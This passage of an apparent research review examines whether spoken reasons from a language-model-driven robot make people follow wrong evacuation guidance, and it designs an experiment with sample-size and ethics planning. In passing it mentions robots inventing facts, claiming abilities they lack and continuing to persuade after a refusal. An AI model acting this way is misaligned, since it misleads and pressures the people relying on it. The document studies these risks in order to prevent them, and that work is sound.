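In the main experiments, if someone rated their trust above 8, the AI added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong, such as another illness that could explain the symptoms. If they rated it below 5, the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer. Each group had 30 members of the public or 20 doctors.

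When trust was high, the reasons for doubt reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10–23%, depending on the task, and improved accuracy by 8–20%. When trust was low, the supporting reasons reduced rejection of right answers by 13–31%. Giving either kind of reason every time worked less well. When the AI was overconfident, highly trusting people were less accurate if they always received reasons for doubt than if they received none.

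The researchers repeated the test with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in place of the simulation.

| When the person and the model disagreed | Same behaviour throughout | Reasons adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right answers rejected, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Final answers correct, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

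These results are encouraging, but the groups were small. The AI's reasons could also have changed how much people trusted it in later rounds, so the high-trust moments in one group may not be comparable with those in the other.

Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In another experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason also reduced overreliance among highly trusting people by making them wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer, with no added reasons. A message that the AI was "thinking" before it answered didn't help people with low trust. A ten-second delay matters little in a quiz, but it is a quarter of the time allowed in Nayyar and Wagner's simulated evacuation.

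The bigger obstacle is measuring how much a stranger trusts the robot. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from a person's earlier rounds. The best estimates correlated with people's own ratings at only about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match, and none of the methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust. The woman in the corridor has no earlier rounds to draw on, and stopping to ask her to rate her trust would be impractical.

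A robot could explain itself only when the person it is guiding hesitates. That would spare everyone else the delay, but people may hesitate because they have noticed something the robot has missed. Restoring trust is also different from helping people judge the robot's guidance. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports that when a robot declined to help, trust initially fell about as much whether or not it explained why, but recovered better over time if it did. In a fire, people would have to decide whether to follow the robot before trust had time to recover.

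### Saying how sure the robot is

A robot can state its uncertainty in a few words, without requiring people to click anything. "I'm 70% sure" is useful only if the robot is right about 70% of the time when it says so. Researchers call such a system calibrated.

Even a calibrated figure changes what the woman should do only if she has other evidence or a way to check. With two staircases and nothing else to go on, she should still go east at 70%. Suppose she sees her colleagues running west, and she judges that this makes the west stairs three times as likely to be the safe ones. All the figures here are invented, and they assume the robot and her colleagues don't share the same mistake.

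Odds for east if the robot is 70% sure: (0.70 / 0.30) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.8, or a 44% chance

Odds for east if the robot is 95% sure: (0.95 / 0.05) ÷ 3 ≈ 6.3, or an 86% chance

She should follow her colleagues in the first case and the robot in the second. If the robot says 95% when it should say 70%, it talks her out of a good decision.

The experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason show that calibration isn't enough to prevent overreliance. Their calibrated AI showed its confidence with every answer, and people still accepted more of its wrong answers when they trusted it more. But every group saw a confidence figure, so the experiments can't show how many more errors people would have accepted without one.

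Spoken uncertainty has had inconsistent effects. A hesitant manner made students less likely to follow the circuit robot but more likely to accept explanations from Khemlani's robot. A language model can also produce "I'm fairly sure" as easily as it produces a reason, so a stated confidence such as 70% would have to come from tests of the whole robot. Drills can provide some of those tests, but a building has few real fires in which to check whether the robot is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure.

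### A robot that shows its records

People might judge a robot's guidance more accurately if it disclosed where its information came from. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Who Should I Believe?* with videos of a Furhat robot that looks after a family's health. In the video, a user comes home and asks the robot to record a training session. The robot does so, then says it is 4 PM and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers the time as 5 PM.

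The 176 participants each watched one of four versions. In the low-transparency versions, the robot only stated its information. In the high-transparency versions, it explained the discrepancy and cited its records, which showed a change to the schedule made from an iPad through the family's shared account. The robot was also either businesslike or sociable. The sociable robot used greetings and gestures, expressed sympathy and recalled earlier conversations. Participants then said what they would do in the user's place.

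| Version | Take it at 4 PM, as the robot said | Take it at 5 PM, as the user remembered | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency, businesslike | 27 | 13 | 3 |
| Low transparency, sociable | 34 | 9 | 2 |
| High transparency, businesslike | 24 | 18 | 3 |
| High transparency, sociable | 28 | 13 | 2 |

Of the 176 participants, 113 (64%) sided with the robot. With low transparency, 61 of 88 did so, compared with 52 of 88 with high transparency. That 10-point drop could easily be chance, and the true effect could be anything from a small rise to a drop of more than 20 points. More people sided with the sociable robot (62 of 88) than with the businesslike one (51 of 88), but that difference wasn't significant either. Ratings of trust hardly differed among the four versions.

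Disclosure had a much clearer effect on how people explained the conflict. With low transparency, half thought the user was the most likely cause, perhaps through misremembering. With high transparency, only 22% did, and the share who thought someone else had altered the robot's information rose from 5% to 35%.

People's suspicions were closely related to their choices. Of those who blamed the user, 87% would take the medication at the time the robot gave, compared with 46% of those who blamed the robot and 34% of those who thought someone had altered its information. It is troubling that so many people would follow medication guidance from a robot they believed to be faulty.

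The researchers call this a tendency towards overtrust, but the video never shows which time is right. A recent change to the schedule might be a child's accident or a doctor's new instruction. The participants were also judging a fictional user's memory, which is easier to doubt than their own.

The study therefore suggests only that this kind of disclosure isn't enough on its own. The robot revealed the history of one entry in its schedule, but not how often its reminders had been wrong, which is the kind of figure that made people warier in Kokje's face-matching experiment.

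A log entry can also give the user a reason to doubt the guidance without showing whether it is wrong. The user could settle the matter by asking the family who had changed the schedule, but the participants had nobody to ask. Likewise, if the corridor robot disclosed that its floor plan was a year old, the woman would know that it might be wrong but not whether it was.

### Something to look at

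*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it helps the person verify the answer, and that for a single decision this matters more than whether the explanation is faithful. A made-up reason can still be useful if it points to something the listener can test, while a faithful account of the robot's calculations may be impossible to check.

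Fok and Weld support this with 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, as the highlighted paths did in the mazes of Vasconcelos and colleagues. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves after the results were known.

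Fok and Weld also describe a limit on what an explanation lets people check. Suppose an AI has to say which of three exits from a maze is nearest, and it draws the path to its choice. Anyone can check that the path is open, but not that the paths to the other two exits are longer. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each of the three. The message "I know the closest exit", which persuaded many people in the simulated evacuation, includes no path to check.

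People notice false spoken reasons when the evidence is in front of them. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car that explained its actions aloud and on the dashboard. In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian. It said either that a pedestrian was crossing, that a cyclist was crossing, or that it was merging right because of a cyclist. Each person saw all three versions of each of their scenes, and the driving was identical across versions.

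| The car's explanation | Would rely on the car in this situation | Confidence in its driving (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Right action, right reason | 36.5% | 5.16 |
| Right action, wrong reason | 24.3% | 3.68 |
| Wrong action, wrong reason | 16.0% | 2.84 |

A wrong reason alone cut the share of people willing to rely on the car by 12 percentage points. People rated Theta's reasons, which were harder to check, almost the same whether its answers were right or wrong. Seeing the three versions probably made the errors stand out, and nobody had to act while the car was talking. Still, the explanations were short and spoken, and people could check them just by looking at the road.

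However, the car always drove correctly, so its false reasons made people distrust good driving. The same could happen in a corridor. If a robot sends people the right way but says there is smoke where there is none, some of them will turn back. A robot that gives checkable reasons has to get both the reasons and the route right. If its language model invents a detail, people could stop trusting correct guidance.

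### Is there time for reasons?

The strongest practical objection is that a robot may have no time to give reasons, as the title of Penn State's research project *CAREER: No Time to Explain* suggests. Penn State reported that Alan Wagner, who worked on most of the evacuation experiments, won the grant for the project. The US National Science Foundation is funding it with $500,000 from June 2021 to May 2027.

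The project aims first to understand which situations, experiences and features of a robot lead people to trust it too much. Its second aim is to let a robot detect when someone trusts it too much, which would supply the information that Srinivasan and Thomason could get only by asking. The third is to develop commands and explanations that match people's trust to what the robot can do, including ways for the robot to assert authority. Asserting authority may help with people who trust the robot too little, but it could make overtrust worse in those who already trust it too much.

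The National Science Foundation lists *Robot Guided Emergency Evacuation from a Simulated Space Station* (2023) under the grant. The group has also published other work since the project began. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a system for staging more threatening evacuations, and the group has published the physical experiments of 2023. Those experiments mainly address the first aim and don't test a robot that recognises overtrust and talks someone out of it.

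The group's earlier work supports the objection about time. In the simulation by Nayyar and colleagues, the long explanation only slowed people down. In a real building, each person who stops to listen may also hold up the people behind.

One option is to give people the reasons beforehand, with a receptionist, a sign or the robot itself telling visitors what the robot can sense, how old its floor plan is, and what to look for at a stairwell door. Nayyar and colleagues could have done this in their physical experiments when an experimenter introduced each person to the robot, before it led them to their room. Pharmer's ship experiment offers some support, since students followed a collision aid more after the researchers had changed it and explained its rules in advance.

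That result was about following good advice, though, and a general warning may do little to help people reject bad advice. Holbrook's robots gave students such a warning, and the students still gave in more than half the time. Reasons given in advance can't include the location of a particular fire, but the robot can use them to teach people a test to apply when the alarm sounds. It then needs only a few words to remind them of the test.

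### Three ways to send her east

Suppose again that the fire is under the east stairs. The woman could check "The west stairs are too hot" only by making the trip the robot is warning her against. The designers could have the robot say something else.

**"Take the east stairs. Look, there's smoke under the west door."** If the robot says this where she can see the west door, she can quickly check for smoke. If there is none, she has good reason to doubt the instruction. But smoke may have drifted there from the fire in the east, in which case the reason is true and the instruction is still wrong. She also learns nothing about the east stairs by looking at the west door. From outside the meeting room, where she can see neither stairwell, she can't check this sentence any better than the original.

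**"Take the east stairs. I'm 70% sure, and I have no reading from there."** If the 70% comes from real tests, this version helps her decide how much weight to give the robot against other evidence, such as colleagues running west. She can't use it to check anything about the fire, and if she is alone, she will probably still go east.

The robot could say, "Take the east stairs. If the door is hot or you see smoke, go back and go west." This includes a reason to doubt the instruction, as the AI in *Adjust for Trust* did, but she can test the instruction herself instead of weighing two arguments. She can do this at the last point where turning back is safe, and she knows what to do if the test fails. The instruction takes a few seconds longer to say, and if the robot is wrong, she loses the time it takes to walk to the door and back. The test can also miss the danger, since a door on the fourth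 floor may still be cool when the fire is at the bottom of the stairs.

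## What evidence is missing, and what experiment would supply it?

To show whether a talking robot's reasons lead people into danger, an experiment would need five features: reasons generated by a language model, a physical robot, objectively wrong guidance, a decision about safety, and a comparison group that hears no reasons. None of the main studies has more than three.

| Study | Language-model reasons | Physical robot | Objectively wrong guidance | Safety decision | Compares reasons with none |
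|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, quiz | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jones and colleagues, arguments by chat | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nayyar and colleagues, simulated evacuation | No | No | No | Simulated | Yes |
| Robinette and colleagues, smoke in a building | No | Yes | Mostly no | Staged | No |
| Holbrook and colleagues, drone task | No | Yes | Yes | Simulated | No |
| Holbrook and colleagues, virtual shooting | No | Virtual | Yes | Simulated | No |
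| González-Oliveras and colleagues, circuits | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rutatola and colleagues, sums | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vonschallen and colleagues, dividing money and food | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hayamizu and colleagues, guide dog | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

No study in the table tests a language model's reasons in a safety decision, and none compares a physical robot's wrong guidance with and without reasons. Hayamizu and colleagues at least varied how much a physical robot said. People walked through a large office with a robotic guide dog. In one condition, it took their request and then said nothing on the way. An expert steered the robot for safety, and people then filled in a seven-item questionnaire. The results show what people thought of the robot, but not whether they would have followed it the wrong way.

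Newer studies don't fill the gap either. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) describes another robotic guide dog, which explains obstacles and its next movements as it walks. People who were more satisfied with the explanations also trusted the robot more, but satisfaction and trust were again measured by ratings. The November 2026 chat experiment by Jones and colleagues measured what people did, but only in a text chat about quiz questions. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) has people meet four robots in a 2.2-metre-wide corridor during a simulated hotel evacuation, but it varies how the robots make way for people, not what they say.

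### An experiment for the corridor

The missing experiment could use the office block from the corridor example, either real or in virtual reality. Participants come to give their opinion of the building. A guide leads each participant to a meeting room on the fourth floor and takes one wrong turn on the way. A few minutes later an alarm sounds, and the guide tells them which stairs to take.

The guide is a robot standing outside the meeting room for half of the participants, and the same voice from a loudspeaker in the same place for the other half. The voice should also have directed the second group to the room, with the same wrong turn, so that both groups have had the same experience of the guide. If the robot points, it should point with every message, because otherwise the pointing could explain a difference between messages.

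Each participant hears one of three messages, all ten words long:

| Message | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare instruction | "Take the east stairs. I repeat, take the east stairs." |
| Placebic reason | "Take the east stairs, because you have to use stairs." |
| Language-model reason | "Take the east stairs, the west stairs are too hot." |

Equal length matters because a longer message takes more time and may hold people's attention better. But repeating an instruction might make it more persuasive, so a small extra group should hear only "Take the east stairs".

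The fire is under the east stairs for half the participants and under the west stairs for the rest, so the same sentence is wrong for some and right for others. Three messages, two sources, and right or wrong guidance make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 groups. Within each group, the researchers should also swap east and west for half the people, in case most people prefer one exit.

This arrangement represents a robot whose language model cannot detect that a sensor is faulty. It does not cover models that give weaker reasons when they are wrong, which would make their errors easier to spot.

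People also need some chance of noticing an error. A thin haze at the end of the corridor nearest the fire would be evidence against the guide's advice when it sends people that way, and evidence for it when it sends them the other way. In every group, a few people should hurry in the opposite direction from the guide's recommendation, so that not everyone obeys the bare instruction. In a pilot, the researchers could adjust the haze and the number of people hurrying the other way until about 60% of participants follow the bare instruction when it is wrong.

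The main measurement is which stairwell door each person opens first. Cameras or a headset can also record which way people were heading before the guide spoke, whether they looked towards the haze, whether they turned back, and how long they took. A small group whose guide shuts down when the alarm sounds would show how many people take those stairs without its guidance. Holbrook's virtual-reality experiment includes a group like this, in which the robot announces, "There is an emergency, I will power down". Questionnaires should come last and count for less, since Wagner reports that people's recorded movements often conflict with what they say they did.

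### How many people it would take

By convention, researchers plan for a 5% risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022), in *Have I Got the Power?*, found that only five of 68 experimental papers from two robotics conferences mentioned any such calculation.

Suppose 60% of people follow the robot's wrong instruction when it gives no reason and 75% when it gives one. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

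n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and 7.85 comes from the 5% and 80% targets. This gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.15² ≈ 149, and a slightly more exact formula gives 152.

Testing whether the robot's body increases the effect of a reason takes many more people, because the test compares two effects, each with its own random error. Suppose the reason raises compliance from 60% to 75% for the robot but leaves it at 60% for the loudspeaker. All four groups contribute to the error, so n ≈ 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.1875 + 0.24 + 0.24) / 0.15² ≈ 317 people per group. Detecting a 15-point change in discrimination takes the same number.

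| What the experiment could detect | People per group | Groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 15-point effect of the robot's reason on wrong guidance | 152 | 2 | 304 |
| A 15-point difference between that effect and the loudspeaker's | 317 | 4 | 1,268 |
| Differences of that size across the whole design | 317 | 12 | 3,804 |

Researchers should recruit more people than the analysis needs, because some will misunderstand the task or guess its purpose. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues tested 486 students and kept the data from 420.

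Most experiments so far have been far too small for this purpose. An experiment with 59 people per group, like the simulated evacuation by Nayyar and colleagues, has about a 41% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75%. If Robinette and colleagues had split their 26 participants into one group given reasons and one given none, the chance would have been about 12%.

Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because an effect usually has to look large to reach statistical significance in a small sample (Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara, 2022, *Crisis Ahead?*). The 22-point rise in the simulated evacuation may therefore be an overestimate, and planning a new experiment around it would be risky. If the true rise were from 60% to 70%, a new experiment would need about 356 people in each group.

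The researchers should also name their main comparison in advance. Twelve groups make 66 possible pairs, and Leichtmann and colleagues point out that even five independent tests carry a 23% risk of at least one false positive. The natural choice is to compare the robot's language-model reason with its bare instruction when both are wrong.

Researchers also need to decide in advance whether to compare effects in odds or percentage points. Among students who received feedback in Jones's third experiment, the planned test compared odds and found no significant difference between how much a good track record helped in conversation and how much it helped with a bare message (p = .566). A rough test in percentage points would have found a significant difference (p ≈ .02).

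### Keeping the model's speech comparable

A model that speaks without a script may argue more forcefully with some participants than with others, as happened in the pilot by Vonschallen and colleagues. Their robot also took about three seconds to reply and couldn't hear people while it was speaking, which would be a serious problem in an evacuation.

The simplest solution is to record the model's reasons beforehand, much as Kim and colleagues prepared Theta's answers. The researchers could give one version of a model a fixed prompt containing the temperature reading, ask for a six-word reason, and repeat this 200 times. They would discard only answers that broke rules set in advance, such as the word limit, then pick 20 at random and record them in the same voice. Using 20 sentences keeps the result from depending on one unusually good one. Picking them at random rather than by hand keeps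 the test focused on the model's typical reasons instead of its most convincing ones.

The prompt can influence the result as much as the choice of model. *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (Ashok, Babel and colleagues, 2026) warns that robots with poorly specified prompts may claim abilities they don't have. A robot that claimed to have a thermometer on every landing might be very persuasive, so readers of the study would need to know whether the prompt had encouraged the claim. The paper also offers an eight-component template for writing and reporting such prompts. The researchers should publish the full prompt, the model version and every recorded sentence.

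A recording can't answer "How do you know?", so a follow-up experiment should let people question a live model. Every conversation would start from the same prompt, and the system would log what the robot said. Two people who didn't know which stairs the participant had taken could code each transcript for the number of reasons the robot gave, any facts it invented, and whether it kept trying to persuade the participant after a refusal. Vonschallen's team used two coders who settled disagreements by discussion. A larger study should also report how often the coders agreed before their discussion.

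According to Wang and colleagues, experimenters sometimes approve a model's replies before the robot speaks them. Approving replies would protect participants from an alarming one, but it would add a delay and make the speech partly the experimenter's. Setting strict limits in the prompt and giving the experimenter a button that stops the session would be better.

### Virtual reality or a staged alarm

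An existing virtual-reality system could run most of this experiment. Holbrook, Wagner and their colleagues built it because physical emergencies are hard to stage. Participants first meet a physical robot in the laboratory. They then sit in a swivelling chair and put on a headset and shoe attachments that let them walk through the virtual world by sliding their feet. When the headset comes on, they see a copy of the same laboratory, with a virtual robot in the same place as the physical one.

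The robot then gives participants a tour of a university building and lets them explore for two minutes. People who follow a robot in a simulation may think they are supposed to, so the robot tells participants they can use any exit at any time and has them choose the way out of this first building. In the next building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before the emergency begins.

Holbrook and colleagues describe a shooting, but *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* also describes a fire that quickly fills the building with smoke. The system tracks people's movements, what they look at, and signs of stress such as grip strength and pupil size. For the missing experiment, researchers would mainly have to add the three messages, the loudspeaker and a second staircase.

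The obvious weakness of virtual reality experiments is that participants know the fire can't burn them. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants take the virtual shooting seriously and behave much as people did in earlier physical experiments, but Wagner wrote in 2021 that physical experiments meant to confirm his laboratory's simulations had given mixed results. A virtual robot also can't fully replace a robot in the room, even after people have met the real one, so virtual reality is a weaker test of how the robot's body affects people than of how the reason it gives affects them.

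Holbrook's team has been adding a suit that uses electrical stimulation to make simulated injuries painful. The suit would raise the stakes, but causing participants pain seems hard to justify in an experiment that compares three sentences.

A staged alarm with a real robot is more convincing but much slower. Nayyar and Wagner had tested nearly 70 people by the time they described their physical experiment in 2023, and the total later reached 112. Wagner warns that word of a fake emergency spreads quickly at a university, so researchers should finish within a few days and nights if they can. Testing 1,268 people one at a time under those conditions isn't realistic.

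Wagner recommends starting with large simulations or virtual-reality studies, then testing only the most promising factors in realistic physical experiments. Here, a virtual-reality study could cover all 12 groups, and a physical experiment with a staged alarm could repeat the main comparison with 304 people. That is nearly three times as many people as in the existing physical experiments, so the staged alarm would probably require several buildings whose occupants don't know one another.

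### Deception, distress and debriefing

Both versions deceive people about what will happen, and the robot gives some of them false information about a danger. In Jones's first experiment, the consent form told students that the study involved some deception and promised a full explanation afterwards. Holbrook's assistants went further and told people that the simulation might include a life-threatening emergency, without saying when. The same warning before a staged alarm would probably reveal that the alarm was staged, which is another reason to do most of the testing in virtual reality.

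Distress is harder to manage. Wagner points out that people who panic in a fake emergency could get hurt, while an unconvincing emergency produces data of doubtful value. In a real building, the stairs that look dangerous would have to be safe, with harmless theatrical haze and a staff member behind the door. The session could end as soon as the participant opened either door, since the experimenters need only that choice. The experiment could also leave out the bystanders who collapse in the smoke in the existing virtual fire.

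In the virtual-reality procedure, the physical robot greets participants afterwards and tells them it is glad they are okay, and an experimenter debriefs them after a final survey. In the missing experiment's debriefing, the experimenter should explain that the researchers planned the robot's error and that following the robot wasn't foolish, and should tell participants to take the next alarm seriously. Wagner notes that many people already assume an alarm is false, and a staged one could strengthen that assumption.

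Sample size is also an ethical matter. Bartlett and colleagues argue that an experiment too small to be informative may not justify the burden on its participants, even if it only takes up their time. It would be hard to defend frightening 26 people for a 12% chance of detecting the effect.

### Which results would count

The worry would gain strong support if clearly more people followed the robot's wrong instruction when it came with a language-model reason than when it came alone. It would be even more serious if the reason increased the number of people following right instructions no more than it did for wrong ones. If the placebic reason worked just as well, the effect would come from the form of a reason rather than its content, and making the model's reasons more accurate would do little to help.

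A nonsignificant result wouldn't count against the worry, because even with 317 people per group and no observed difference, the true rise could be as large as about 8 points. Ruling out a rise of more than 5 points would take about 740 people per group. The researchers should decide beforehand the largest rise they would consider harmless.

The worry would also weaken if giving reasons raised compliance with correct guidance much more than with wrong guidance, for example by 20 points versus 5. The break-even calculation could then use figures from an emergency instead of a quiz.

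The loudspeaker groups would show how far the existing evidence applies to robots. If a reason has nearly the same effect whether it comes from a loudspeaker or a robot, researchers can study most of the problem with voices and headsets, which are much cheaper. If the reason has a much larger effect when it comes from a robot, the experiments on screens have underestimated the danger.
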